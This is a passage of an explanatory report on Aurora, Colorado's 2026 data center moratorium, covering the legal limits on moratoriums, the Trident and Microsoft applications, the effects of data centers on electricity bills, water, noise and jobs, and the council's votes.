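Section 24-68-102.5 has an exception that lets a local government apply new rules to pending applications if it needs them immediately to protect public health and safety. Residents were worried about noise and air pollution, so the council could have tried to use the exception. But data centers had operated in Aurora for decades, and in August the council had chosen to keep accepting applications while it wrote new rules. A judge might well have questioned whether one more data center had become an urgent danger by October.

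The city might have had a stronger argument that the act did not cover Vantage's application. The section protects applications for a site specific development plan, and each local government must specify by ordinance or resolution which of its approvals count as one. In Boulder, for example, applicants on certain projects can request vested rights, according to the City of Boulder's *Vested Rights Options and Waiver*. The City of Aurora's *Zoning and Subdivision Procedures* also treats vested rights separately, and the city must give extra notice before it creates a vested right. If an ordinary Aurora site plan does not count as a site specific development plan, or counts only when the developer asks, Vantage might have had no protection under the act. It is unclear which approvals Aurora has specified.

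Aurora's past practice favors Vantage, however. When the city replaced its development code in 2019, it kept the old requirements for every application it had already accepted as complete and applied the new code to incomplete ones, according to the City of Aurora's *General Provisions* (2019). The provision covered only that change of code, but Vantage could have cited it to argue that the city was treating Trident worse than earlier applications.

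Vantage had the stronger case but could have lost. Coffman could reasonably have thought stopping Trident was worth a lawsuit, and another council member could reasonably have refused to risk public money on a moratorium that might not apply to the project.

### How long a moratorium can last

Even a moratorium that applied only to new projects would have needed a legal basis. The main precedent is the Colorado Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Droste v. The Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin*. In March 2003, Pitkin County, which includes Aspen, stopped processing most land use applications in two areas while it prepared a master plan, which state law required it to finish by January 2004. The Droste family, who owned land there, sued, arguing that the moratorium, which lasted about ten months, exceeded a six-month limit in state law.

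The court ruled for the county. It held that the six-month limit applied to moratoriums that a county adopted without a public hearing, and Pitkin had held hearings. The Local Government Land Use Control Enabling Act of 1974 gave local governments broad power to plan and regulate land use. In the majority's view, this implied that a county could suspend its reviews for a reasonable time while it prepared a master plan.

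The case helps anyone defending an indefinite moratorium because Pitkin's first ordinance had no end date and was to last until "formally terminated by the Board of County Commissioners". A second ordinance extended the moratorium until the county finished the plan, which the commissioners expected to do by January 1. Justice Eid, joined by Justice Coats, dissented. Eid objected that nothing would have prevented the moratorium from lasting 20 or 30 months, and that a landowner could find out whether it had gone on too long only through "extended litigation". Eid accepted that counties might need longer moratoriums but thought it was up to the legislature to allow them.

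The lack of an end date would not by itself have made Coffman's moratorium illegal. But the majority approved a halt of limited length, tied to a plan that the state had ordered the county to write. Aurora had chosen to write its data center rules, and no state deadline applied. The moratorium would have been easier to defend in court if its text had ended it as soon as the council adopted those rules. Even then, if the members had spent a year debating setbacks, a court might have decided that the delay was no longer reasonable.

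Aurora also had an advantage over Pitkin County. Colorado counties have only the powers the state gives them, while Aurora is a home-rule city, so the state constitution lets it govern many local matters under its own charter. The six-month limit in the Droste case was written for counties.

The short notice for a special meeting may not have mattered either. Pitkin County's charter allowed emergency ordinances, so its moratorium took effect nearly a month before the public hearing, and the majority accepted the later hearing. Wiles's August proposal was an emergency resolution, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*. Still, the hearings were central to the court's reasoning, so Aurora would have been wise to hold one soon after the vote.

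The precedent is much less useful against Trident. A representative of the Drostes had discussed three possible projects with the county in February 2003, but the family had not filed an application for any of them when the moratorium began. The court therefore had no reason to decide whether a county could freeze an application it was already reviewing.

### Whether the city would have owed compensation

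Vantage might have claimed that Aurora had taken its property, an argument the Drostes did not make against the county. The US Constitution requires a government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it burdens an owner severely enough, even if the owner keeps the land.

The US Supreme Court considered moratoriums in Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The landowners argued that this was automatically a taking because they could not use their land during that time. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that judges must weigh each case by how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.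 The Court also suggested that a moratorium longer than one year might deserve special skepticism, but it did not set a one-year limit.

In the Droste case, the Colorado Supreme Court relied on Tahoe-Sierra to explain that moratoriums are meant to keep landowners from rushing to build before new rules arrive.

A takings claim by Vantage would have been weak, at least at first. The Tahoe landowners could build almost nothing, whereas a data center moratorium would have left the Windler land open to any other use the zoning allowed. Vantage could have pointed to the money it had spent designing the project, but a developer still awaiting approval should expect some risk of delay.

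An indefinite moratorium would have become riskier for the city over time, especially after the first year. Under Tahoe-Sierra, the most important factors are how long the halt actually lasts and how much harm it does, so a moratorium without an end date can be safer than one with an end date if the council lifts it sooner. If Aurora had adopted Coffman's moratorium in late October and lifted it when the new setback was due to take effect, around January 20, it would have lasted about three months. The moratorium the council passed on November 23 will last about ten months if it runs to the end of September 2027. Because that is less than a year and close to the length of Pitkin County's, the city should be able to defend it fairly easily against a developer that had not yet applied.

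### Who could have refused Trident

Aurora could also have refused Trident under its existing rules. Under city procedures, the planning director, rather than the mayor or council, normally makes the first decision on a site plan, without a public hearing. The director can refer an unusually complex project, or one with potentially serious effects on a neighborhood, to the Planning and Zoning Commission, whose seven members the council appoints.

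The applicant or the owner of an adjacent property can then appeal to the council within ten days, or the council can pass a motion to review the decision before it takes effect. Someone who lived a few streets from Trident could not have appealed and would have needed a council member to propose a review.

The city's notice rules are similarly narrow. When an application arrives, the city notifies the owners of neighboring land and any registered neighborhood group within a mile. A homeowner who belonged to no such group might hear nothing, which may be partly why Ray Czaplewski felt "blindsided".

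If the council had taken up the case, it would have had to apply the criteria in the city code, and could not have refused a plan simply because residents opposed it. Its discretion would have depended on which criteria applied. The City of Aurora's *Development Applications*, a 2024 version of the code, required large projects in some parts of the city to be compatible with their surroundings in size and scale and to reduce any harm to the area as far as practicable. In another part of the city, the planning director generally had to approve a plan that complied with the city's standards. A conditional use faced a stricter test because it could not change "the predominant character of the surrounding area".

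It is unclear which test applied to Trident. If it was one of the broader ones, the council might have been able to refuse an 860,000-square-foot project near homes without a new rule. This would have been legally safer than a moratorium, because Vantage could not have complained that the city had changed the rules after it applied. The company would have had to argue about the evidence on noise, scale and harm to the neighborhood.

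However, Coffman might have made a refusal harder to defend. He had publicly promised to halt the project, so if he had taken part in a hearing on the site plan, Vantage could have argued that he had made up his mind before hearing the evidence. A mayor can campaign for a moratorium without that problem because it is a general policy.

### A moratorium could have kept Vantage at Windler

Vantage was looking for another site in October, but its pending application covered only Windler, so an indefinite moratorium on new applications could have kept it from building elsewhere in Aurora. Windler might then have been its only chance to build in the city, which would have given it a strong reason to stay and sue.

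A moratorium could therefore have hurt the residents who most wanted Trident to move. Supporters of the moratorium could reply that Vantage might never have looked for another site without the threat of tougher rules. Both could be true, and if so, the threat of a moratorium was more useful against Trident than a moratorium itself would have been, unless the council made an exception for the new site.

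By mid-November, the council was considering Trident separately from the moratorium. Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026) reported on November 18 that members would vote on both measures. It is unclear what the relocation rule would have done, but the city would have had less need for it if the moratorium could have stopped Trident at Windler. Mark Freeman, apparently speaking for Vantage, said at the time that the company had not decided to move the project.

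### Microsoft's application

After Vantage withdrew, Microsoft's proposed data center became the main test of how the moratorium treats pending applications. According to city documents described by The Denver Focal, Microsoft revised its October application on Friday, November 20, and a city letter set the review cycle to start on Monday, November 23. The council passed the moratorium that night. Microsoft owns the land and in October had also filed a subdivision plat, a map dividing land into lots.

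Microsoft's application seems to have been in time to avoid the moratorium, by weeks or by hours depending on which date counts. Under section 24-68-102.5, it is the day Microsoft submitted the application, which was in October. Under the approach Aurora took in 2019, it would be the day the city accepted the application as complete. The planning director has ten days to tell an applicant what is missing, and the city does not review an application until it is complete, so the city had probably accepted Microsoft's by November 23.

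The moratorium's exact wording on pending applications is unclear, but the city appears to be treating Microsoft's as exempt. Harford reported on December 1 that Microsoft was moving forward despite the moratorium. The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026) described the application as having "slipped in just before the moratorium took effect". If Vantage had kept its application active until November 23, Trident would presumably have been exempt too.

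Dan Bergander, a member of the residents' group Join Unite, told The Denver Focal that Vantage's decision to move and the coming moratorium "took the stress off us". The group soon learned about Microsoft. Bergander asked for a plain summary of the site plan and wanted to know whether this was "just the first building of five buildings".

The November article gave the size of Microsoft's project as about 385,000 square feet, but the December article put it at 1.5 million. The larger figure is about four times the smaller one, so it may describe a campus of four similar buildings, with the current application covering only the first. If so, later buildings might need new applications, because a developer that builds in phases in Aurora applies for permits and approvals for each phase. Those applications would be subject to the moratorium until it ended and to the new setback after that. If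 the current application covers all 1.5 million square feet, the whole campus might avoid both.

Gary Zimmerman told The Denver Focal that Microsoft's land was "literally across the street" from an area zoned for homes, so the proposed 750-foot setback would limit where the company could build. But Microsoft applied before the council adopted the setback, so it could argue that the rule doesn't apply to its project, as Vantage could have argued about a moratorium.

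Wiles seemed to think she would have to persuade the company. She said that "it feels like history is repeating itself" and hoped for a compromise that would give Microsoft space a little farther from homes. The planning director, or the council on review, could still refuse the project if it failed to meet the older criteria.

The moratorium could hinder the compromise Wiles wants. A plan with minor changes might still be protected by its original filing date, but a different site would almost certainly require a new application. The Denver Focal reports that the moratorium covers most of the city, and it is unclear which areas it leaves out. To apply for a site farther from homes, Microsoft would have to find land in one of those areas, get an exception from the council, or wait until the moratorium ended. Meanwhile, its application for the site across the street could go ahead.

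## What data centers cost and bring to Aurora

Of the harms data centers cause, Aurora's council can do the most about noise and the least about higher electricity bills. The city's existing data centers use very little of its water. They bring tax revenue and plenty of construction work, but few permanent jobs.

Much of the best evidence comes from outside Aurora. The editorial board of the local newspaper, Sentinel Colorado, complained about this on October 15, the day the paper reported Mayor Mike Coffman's call for a special meeting. *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026) argued that the city needed "vetted, site-specific evidence to distinguish genuine hazards from speculation". That standard is sensible, but a data center's noise can't be measured before it is built. For a project like Trident, the council would have had to rely on the developer's forecasts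 and on measurements from similar data centers.

### Electricity bills

Arvin Martinez, an Aurora resident, told Denver7 in August that a new data center would mean higher electricity bills for people who "already have trouble paying". Nathan Steele of Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, said, "Data centers do not raise your (electricity) rates," and "Data centers pay their own way." Harford (2026) quoted Steele in *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations* on September 30, two days after the protest against Trident. Most of Aurora is in Arapahoe County.

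Who is right depends on what it costs to serve the new customer. A utility has to pay for its power plants and lines however much electricity people use, and it recovers the money through everyone's bills. A data center adds to the utility's costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity, which spreads the existing costs more thinly. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses:

100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours

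Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year at an average price of $100 each, and the 100-megawatt site then becomes a customer. If serving the site adds $60 million a year to the utility's costs, the average price needed to cover all costs falls to about $97.50. If it adds $120 million, perhaps because the utility has to build a new power plant, the average price rises to about $103. The average stays at $100 if the site adds $87.6 million. Whether Steele is right could therefore vary from one data center to another.

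The average price also doesn't show how regulators divide the costs. If a data center gets a discount, the average might fall while households pay more.

A bigger danger is that Xcel builds for data centers that never arrive. In one six-month period in 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests to Xcel totaling 4,000 megawatts, while more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), a news site. Government Technology reported that potential data centers accounted for 62 percent of Xcel's projected energy growth.

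Xcel wanted to add up to 14,000 megawatts of new power plants, and state regulators approved about 6,000. Their chair, Eric Blank, still called that "an over $15 billion commitment from customers", CBS News reported. The regulators also complained that Xcel was "unwilling to share the financial risk" of large customers failing to appear, according to The Colorado Sun. Xcel would have had less reason to refuse to share that risk if it were confident that data centers would always cover their costs.

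Residents cannot easily check Steele's claim against their own bills, because bills also rise for other reasons. In November 2025, Xcel requested a general rate increase that would add about $9.94 a month to the average household's bill, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*. The regulators' decision spared residential customers more than $60 million a year, but many would still pay more, according to AARP Colorado's *PUC Decision Avoids $60.6 Million in Additional Annual Costs for Ratepayers*. Neither source shows how much of the increase, if any, came from data centers.

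### The QTS discount

The QTS campus on Gun Club Road is the best local test of Steele's claim. In 2023, while QTS was building the campus, Xcel asked regulators to approve a discounted electricity rate for it. The rate was confidential, but The Colorado Sun's *Aurora data center to become one of Xcel's biggest customers* (2023) described the arguments over it.

QTS would not have had to pay two charges that other customers pay, one for new transmission lines and one for power that Xcel buys when demand exceeds its own supply. Erin O'Neill, chief economist at the state's utilities commission, wanted QTS to pay both because the campus would clearly add to peak demand. The state's consumer advocate supported some discount but called this one an "excessive subsidy". Ronald Hernandez, a financial analyst in the advocate's office, said it would probably leave other customers covering some of QTS's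 costs. The office proposed a discount of 15 percent for five years and 10 percent for the next five.

QTS replied that it needed the low rate. Travis Wright, a QTS vice president, said electricity makes up 40 percent of the cost of running a data center and told regulators that the rate was "a critical factor" in choosing Aurora. The campus has its own $28 million high-voltage lines.

State officials responsible for examining the deal doubted that the data center would cover its own costs. The regulators' final ruling on the discount could not be established, however, so the case does not prove that households subsidize QTS. Any effect on bills is probably still growing, because QTS expected to take ten years to reach full capacity. As of June 2026, Colorado had no operating data center that used 100 megawatts or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

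### Xcel's proposed rules for large customers

Xcel has since proposed terms that would make Steele's claim more credible. In April 2026 it filed a tariff, a set of prices and conditions, for new customers that need 50 megawatts or more. Each customer would have to pay for the power plants and transmission lines it requires and sign a contract for at least 15 years. It would have to pay for at least 80 percent of the contracted power even if it used less, and if it left early, it would owe all the remaining minimum monthly bills.

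Consumer advocates mostly liked the plan. Joseph Pereira, director of the state consumer advocate's office, called it "a good framework", and Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG wanted the commission to "check Xcel's math". In *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers*, published by the free-market Independence Institute, Montalbano warned that overly strict terms could drive data centers off Colorado's grid. Households would then no longer share fixed costs with the data centers and might pay more.

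The tariff would leave some risk with other customers even if it worked as planned. Power plants and lines usually last longer than 15 years, so somebody still has to pay for them if the data center leaves when its contract ends. A utility can also build equipment that serves several customers at once. The Kansas Department of Commerce promotes business and has little reason to exaggerate this problem, but its *DC Mythbuster* (2026) says utilities can ask for higher rates to pay for lines and substations that serve growing demand, even though state law forbids direct subsidies for data centers' electricity.

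Minnesota's regulators approved a similar Xcel tariff on May 15, with 15-year contracts, according to Fresh Energy's *Commission approves Xcel Energy's large load tariff* (2026). It is unclear whether Colorado's regulators have approved the one proposed there. Until a tariff is in place, they require Xcel to negotiate with data centers using principles that include long contracts, deposits and exit fees, though these are less binding than a tariff, according to KUNC's *More data centers are coming to Colorado* (2025).

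### What the state controls

The Colorado Public Utilities Commission decides what Xcel may build and charge, and Aurora's council has no vote on either. A moratorium could keep a data center out of Aurora but could not stop it from connecting to Xcel's grid in the next town. Aurora households would share the effect on rates in both cases.

Aurora can still argue its case before the Colorado Public Utilities Commission. Denver and Boulder both asked to take part in the commission's tariff proceeding, according to a written commission decision. It is unclear whether Aurora did. For a council worried about electricity bills, joining the proceeding would probably be more useful than a local moratorium.

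State legislators tried and failed to regulate data centers in 2026. Senate Bill 26-102 would at first have required new data centers drawing more than 30 megawatts to report their annual water and energy use to the state health department, according to Cole's *Colorado killed its only data center water bills*. A later version would have required operators to match all their electricity use with renewable power from 2031, sign utility contracts for at least 15 years or pay upfront, and cover certain infrastructure costs, according to *Data Centers in Colorado*, by the law firm Spencer Fane. Legislators also added labor standards and a tax incentive.

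House Bill 26-1030 would have offered tax breaks to developers who met certain conditions, including water efficiency standards. To qualify, a developer would have had to invest at least $250 million but create only ten permanent jobs.

Neither bill got out of committee. The House bill died on May 7, and four days later a Senate committee voted 9–0 to shelve the other at the request of its sponsor, Senator Cathy Kipp. Cole reported that 238 lobbyists had registered positions on one or both bills. Vantage had five lobbyists registered against the Senate bill on the first day of the session. The lobbying's effect is hard to judge because the bill had also become much longer and more complicated by the end. Kipp said the bill would return in the next session.

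Because the Senate bill failed, cities had no statewide source of data. Aurora, Colorado, could require annual reports itself, as Aurora, Illinois, does. Councilmember Amy Wiles wanted the public to see such figures, and the city already has some of them because it runs its own water utility.

### Water

Martinez also feared that a data center would take "what little water we have". The worry is reasonable in a dry region, but the evidence suggests that a new data center in Aurora would use little water.

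The University of Southern California's *Data centers guide* (2026) compares a data center's cooling to that of a motorcycle or car engine. An evaporative system loses water as vapor, so the operator has to keep replacing it, while a closed-loop system needs little new water after the operator fills the pipes.

Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water. The Federation of American Scientists uses an industry average of 1.8 liters. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site running at full power would consume about 417 million gallons a year, roughly as much as 6,500 Colorado households. A closed-loop site of the same size could use almost none, so water use depends much more on the choice of cooling system than on the number of data centers.

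Forecasts of water use for the same data center can also differ widely. CoreSite's planned 60-megawatt campus in Denver would use an estimated 235,000 gallons a day, according to Cole, while the Federation of American Scientists puts its maximum at 805,000. Both figures could be correct if one describes a typical day and the other the hottest day of the year, but a council that saw only one would misjudge the campus's water use.

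Marshall Brown of Aurora Water said in the summer that the city's nine data centers together used 0.3 percent of its water supply, Axios reported. If the five data centers then in development used as much on average as the existing ones, the share would rise to about 0.5 percent. The new centers may be larger, but they also face stricter limits. Aurora has had water restrictions for data centers since 2023, well before the council banned evaporative cooling.

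A moratorium on data centers would save Aurora very little water, less than households would save by cutting their use modestly. Even a small share of water use can matter in a drought, though. In May, for the first time since 2002, neighboring Denver's water utility began draining one of its reservoirs to reduce evaporation.

However, the restrictions that protect Aurora's water may have made its electricity and noise problems slightly worse. Closed-loop cooling uses more electricity, and its fans and chillers make noise.

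### Noise

A data center's cooling equipment runs day and night, and much of the sound is a low hum. Colorado's noise law uses dB(A), a scale that gives less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well at moderate volumes. A meter set to dB(A) subtracts about 19 decibels from a hum at 100 hertz, while a meter set to dB(C) subtracts less than 1 decibel. Low sounds also pass through walls more easily than high ones. A data center can therefore meet a legal limit while people indoors still find the hum hard to ignore.

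The Federation of American Scientists estimates that dB(A) readings understate the low-frequency noise from data centers by more than 10 decibels. Weld County, north of Aurora, responded by adding a limit of 65 dB(C) at the property line. The federation was unsure whether that was the right limit and recommended a two-year state study.

A complaint from Loudoun County, Virginia, is the most relevant because it concerns a Vantage site. The county has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Kasey Hatch, who lives about half a mile from the site, told the newspaper Loudoun Now that the hum was audible indoors and had led Hatch to use earplugs and sleeping medication, according to a summary by Development Docket (2026). The county's noise limit is 55 decibels.

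Half a mile is also the outer distance in the setback that Aurora's council advanced in December. The Virginia case doesn't necessarily mean that this larger buffer is too small, because the Virginia site runs gas turbines for power, while Trident would have taken its electricity from Xcel. Turbines that run continuously are a different source of noise from cooling fans or diesel generators that start up for tests and power cuts.

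The Virginia case is more relevant to how Aurora defines a data center. Loudoun County's zoning counted "associated utility infrastructure" as part of a data center, so Vantage could put turbines in one of its three approved buildings without another review. If Aurora's new rules use a similarly broad definition, a power plant could be built near homes without the council ever discussing it.

Ordinary cooling fans can also disturb people. *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024) describes a site that cools its servers with outside air. It was fairly quiet above 70 degrees Fahrenheit and grew louder as the temperature dropped and the fans drew in more cool air. Residents reported that the noise peaked at about 50 degrees, so a sound test on a hot afternoon would not capture the noise at its loudest. Aurora's nights are typically around 50 degrees in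 spring and fall, when people might otherwise sleep with the windows open.

These are residents' reports from one county, and noise depends heavily on the equipment and the surrounding land. No noise measurement from the edge of an Aurora data center could be found. The city could cheaply measure noise from the QTS campus on several cool nights, in both dB(A) and dB(C), at the boundary and at the nearest homes. Those measurements would have been close to the site-specific evidence the Sentinel wanted, though QTS and Vantage might use different cooling equipment.

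The council clearly has the power to regulate data center noise. It can require setbacks, quieter equipment, sound walls and noise tests after a building opens. These requirements are easier to apply before construction than after, which is the best reason to treat noise as urgent.

### Diesel generators

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. Colorado Newsline's *As states spend millions to woo data centers* (2026) describes 14 generators beside CoreSite's new building in north Denver, each the size of a shipping container and yards from a half-built senior living center.

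The generators should rarely run. The operator of a data center proposed in Colorado Springs would test them monthly, according to Axios' *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs* (2026). If each test lasted an hour, a generator would run for 12 hours a year, or about 0.1 percent of the time. During a long power cut, though, all the generators might run at once, and neighbors would breathe the exhaust until the power returned.

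The risk also depends on how polluted the air already is. People near CoreSite's building are exposed to more toxic air pollutants than those in 93 percent of Colorado's census tracts, according to News From The States. More than 200 of them signed a proposal asking the company to measure its emissions and pay for an independent health study. The same generators might do less harm on the open edge of Aurora if no homes were nearby.

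No air measurements from around an operating Colorado data center could be found, so the evidence on health is weaker than the evidence on noise. The Federation of American Scientists recommends continuous monitoring at large data centers within three miles of homes, schools or farms. State health officials issue generator permits, but Aurora can decide where on a site the generators go. A setback from homes would reduce exposure to both exhaust and noise, which is another reason to settle the distance first.

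### Jobs and tax revenue

Data centers create far more jobs during construction than in operation. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Colorado's 17 proposed data centers would create about 28,700 construction jobs, an average of nearly 1,700 each. A completed 100-megawatt site would have about 43 permanent jobs, many of them in low-paid work such as security and cleaning.

Figures from individual projects are similar. QTS says its campus in Eagle Mountain, Utah, created more than 2,000 construction jobs and more than 100 permanent ones, according to a presentation from the Utah Legislature. The same presentation shows that 22 of 27 subsidized data centers in Illinois created exactly 20 jobs, the minimum the state required for the subsidy. Those operators evidently either hired only as many people as the subsidy required or stopped counting at 20.

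The stronger economic argument is about taxes. Yuriy Gorlov, a vice president of the Aurora Economic Development Council, told The Colorado Sun in 2023 that a data center was "a low-burden for services and it generates a lot of taxes". Data centers have few employees, so they put little traffic on the roads. Gorlov also expected the QTS campus to attract aerospace and logistics companies, but it is unclear whether it has.

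The Federation of American Scientists expects all 17 proposed projects to bring in $144 million over ten years, or about $850,000 a year for each. That would help a city as large as Aurora but would not change its budget much. A single project can bring in more. CoreSite negotiated a deal in which Denver would have returned half the sales and use taxes from the company's new data center, up to $9 million. CoreSite would have received the full amount only if it owed at least $18 million in those taxes.

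Government Technology reported that CoreSite gave up that deal after council members raised questions about water and energy, but still planned to build the data center. The first of its three planned buildings was under construction in 2026. Denver therefore stands to keep tax revenue from that building that the city had been prepared to give back.

### The ban on tax incentives

A tax incentive is worth offering only if the developer would otherwise go somewhere else. A city that refunds half of a company's tax gains the other half if the refund attracted the company, but loses the refunded half if the company would have come anyway.

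In August, commissioners in Douglas County, south of Aurora, unanimously approved a tax rebate for a data center in Parker. The rebate is worth an estimated $19 million over 35 years and the project should create 16 permanent jobs, according to Melito (2026), in *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center*. That comes to about $34,000 a year for each job. The county may still benefit overall if the remaining taxes are large enough and the company would not have built there without the rebate.

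Aurora and Arapahoe County also gave QTS tax breaks, "to get them in the door", as Gorlov put it. The value of those tax breaks could not be established. Wright's testimony suggests that Xcel's discounted electricity was the bigger attraction.

By early November, some people in Aurora wanted to end such incentives, Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*. On November 9, when the council advanced its ban, Alison Coombs objected that members could already vote on each incentive (Harford, 2026).

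Coombs was right about the procedure. Under the city's program, a qualifying business may get back part of the new sales and use taxes on its construction materials and equipment. The council must approve each agreement at a public meeting and can always refuse, according to the City of Aurora's *Economic Development Incentives Tracking Report*.

A ban on refunds could still help. Developers would know not to count on one, and council members would not have to negotiate with a company that threatened to leave. However, a later council could probably repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, so it would offer less protection than it seems to.

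The ban would also take away a bargaining tool. The failed House bill would have given tax breaks only to data centers that met water standards, and Aurora could attach conditions to its own, such as quieter cooling or public reports on energy use. The city might have offered Vantage a refund for building farther from homes. It is unclear whether the council gave the ban final approval.

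## Why the votes were missing in October and present in November

On August 10, Aurora's council rejected Amy Wiles's proposed pause by six votes to five, with Mayor Mike Coffman in the majority. By October, Coffman had changed sides, which should have been enough to reverse that result. But a moratorium failed on October 26 and again on November 9, then passed on November 23.

The most likely explanation is that six votes were not enough, because Coffman wanted the moratorium quickly and councils often need a larger majority to put a law into effect at once. If so, some members who had opposed a pause in August changed sides in late November, when the new text had an end date and Vantage was giving up the Windler site. Much of this is inference, because it is unclear what majority Aurora's charter requires or how each member voted after August.

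### The four votes

| Date | Measure | Result | How members voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Wiles's pause | Rejected, 6–5 | For: Coombs, Horton, Jackson, Medina, Wiles. Against: Andrews, Bergan, Gardner, Hancock, Lawson, Mayor Coffman |
| October 26 | Moratorium, probably indefinite | Rejected | Unclear |
| November 9 | Moratorium, length unclear | Failed | Unclear |
| November 23 | Moratorium through September 2027 | Passed | Unclear |

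Sentinel Colorado named the five members who opposed Wiles in August. The five names on the other side follow by elimination.

The council may not have formally voted on a moratorium on November 9. *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances* (Harford, 2026) refers to "another failed push", which could mean either that the council voted the measure down or that supporters failed to get it onto the agenda.

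### Why Coffman's support was not enough

A single absence could have defeated the moratorium, because a tied motion normally fails. If one of Wiles's August allies had been away, Coffman and the other four would have tied with the five opponents. That could easily explain why Coffman cancelled the special meeting, which he had called at short notice. It explains the later failures less well, because October 26 and November 9 fit the council's usual schedule that fall of meeting every other Monday, so members probably knew the dates well in advance. One supporter might still have missed both meetings through illness or travel.

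One member changing their mind would also have been enough. A member who backed a pause in August could have worried by October about a lawsuit from Vantage, or doubted that a moratorium would stop Trident. But dropping the moratorium after the September protest would have meant resisting public pressure just as the mayor was moving toward the residents' position. No member appears to have announced such a change.

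The missing end date is a more plausible reason for losing a supporter, but only if Wiles's August pause was indefinite, as Sentinel Colorado reported. Denver7 and The Center Square, which interviewed Wiles afterward, both reported that it was six months long. Sentinel Colorado's article also mentions public commenters who praised a six-month moratorium, although they may have prepared their remarks before the council dropped the separate six-month plan.

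If Sentinel Colorado is right, five members had already accepted an indefinite pause, so the lack of an end date should not have deterred them in October. If the other two outlets are right, one of the five could have accepted a six-month moratorium but rejected an indefinite one. In that case, though, Coffman could have brought back Wiles's six-month version, added his own vote and won six to five. He may have been too committed to an indefinite moratorium to do that in October. It is harder to see why he would not have done it by November 9, after losing once.

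The remaining possibility is that the measure needed more than a simple majority. Under Aurora's ordinary procedure, the 750-foot setback was due to take effect 44 days after its first vote. On the same schedule, a moratorium that won its first vote on October 26 would have started around December 9, giving developers more than six weeks to file applications first.

Coffman therefore had a strong reason to ask for emergency passage, which lets a law take effect immediately. Many city charters allow this only if two-thirds or three-quarters of the council agrees, which would be eight or nine of eleven votes. Coffman, Wiles and Wiles's four allies from August would have had six votes, two or three short.

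Mayor Coffman's vote might not have counted. He voted on Curtis Gardner's resolution in August, which passed seven to four, so he can evidently vote on a resolution without a tie. The rule may be different for an ordinance, which a city normally uses to change its code. If the mayor can vote on ordinances only to break a tie, a two-thirds majority would take seven of the ten members, and the five August supporters would have been two votes short regardless of Coffman's position.

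The August vote is the main evidence against this explanation. Denver7 called Wiles's measure an "emergency resolution" and, like Sentinel Colorado, described the mayor's vote as the tiebreaker, which suggests that six votes would have passed it. But the outlets may not have checked what majority an emergency measure needed. Or the charter may require a smaller majority for an emergency resolution than for an emergency ordinance, and Coffman may have needed an ordinance in October.

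Coffman probably wanted emergency passage in October, judging in part by how the moratorium eventually passed. The measure had failed on November 9, so the November 23 vote cannot have been the second of two ordinary votes on it. Yet The Denver Focal's coverage of Microsoft's application treats the moratorium as taking effect right after the November 23 vote, so the council evidently used a faster procedure.

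Sentinel Colorado labels its articles with some of the people and places they concern. Harford's November 6 story that Coffman was still pursuing a moratorium was labeled with the names of the mayor and exactly the five members who had opposed Wiles in August. The same five names appear on the story about the November 9 failure, along with that of Alison Coombs, whose comment on tax incentives it quoted. The labels are a small further clue that the five may still have been the obstacle. If only those five opposed the moratorium and everyone else was present and supported it, it would have had enough votes to pass by a simple majority.

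The labels do not record votes, so they cannot settle the matter. The label list on the October 26 story also includes Coombs and Gianina Horton, both August supporters, and omits Wiles, Alli Jackson and Ruben Medina. One of those three may have been absent, or the story may not have featured them. Wiles is the only council member in the labels on Harford's report of the cancellation, so "their votes" could have meant those of Wiles and some allies.

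If a simple majority was enough, the moratorium could have passed in November because one earlier supporter came back, without any of the five August opponents changing sides. If emergency passage needed eight or nine votes, at least two of those opponents must have changed sides.

### Vantage's request and withdrawal

Three days after Coffman cancelled the special meeting, Harford reported that Vantage had asked the city to hold off on new rules and a moratorium while it looked for another site. A moratorium could have blocked the company's application for a new site in Aurora, and new rules on distance might have disqualified a site it was about to buy.

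The request gave members who wanted Trident away from homes a reason to wait, since Vantage might find another site. But Vantage had not withdrawn its application. If its search failed, it could return to Windler and still argue that the older rules applied, and other developers could apply in the meantime.

Coffman apparently rejected any delay, and four days later the council voted down the moratorium. Whatever the members' reasons, the vote gave Vantage half of what it had asked for. In practice Vantage also got most of the other half, because the council did not advance a setback until December.

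Some members may have voted no on October 26 to give Vantage time. That would explain why a moratorium failed in front of residents shouting "shame", but not the cancellation a week earlier, unless the company had already made its request privately.

For the next few weeks, Coffman's distrust looked reasonable. When he renewed his push in early November, Harford quoted Mark Freeman, apparently a Vantage representative, as saying, "No decision has been made to relocate the project." Sentinel Colorado printed the same sentence on November 18. The company had asked Aurora to wait while it looked for a new site, but it had not promised to use one. But a developer negotiating for land has good reason not to announce a move before it has a deal, since the seller could raise the price.

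The November 18 article also reported that the council would vote on a Trident relocation rule alongside a new moratorium proposal. It is unclear what the rule said or whether it passed. It could have been meant to force Trident to move, or to make a move easier, perhaps by exempting a replacement site from the moratorium.

The second reading is more likely. An order to leave Windler would have risked the lawsuit that Coffman had mentioned in October, whereas an exemption would have solved the problem behind Vantage's request. The article's labels include Powhaton Road, which runs through eastern Aurora, so the council may have had a particular area in mind. The moratorium that passed also covers only most of the city, and the part it leaves out could be where the council expected Trident to go, though nothing confirms this.

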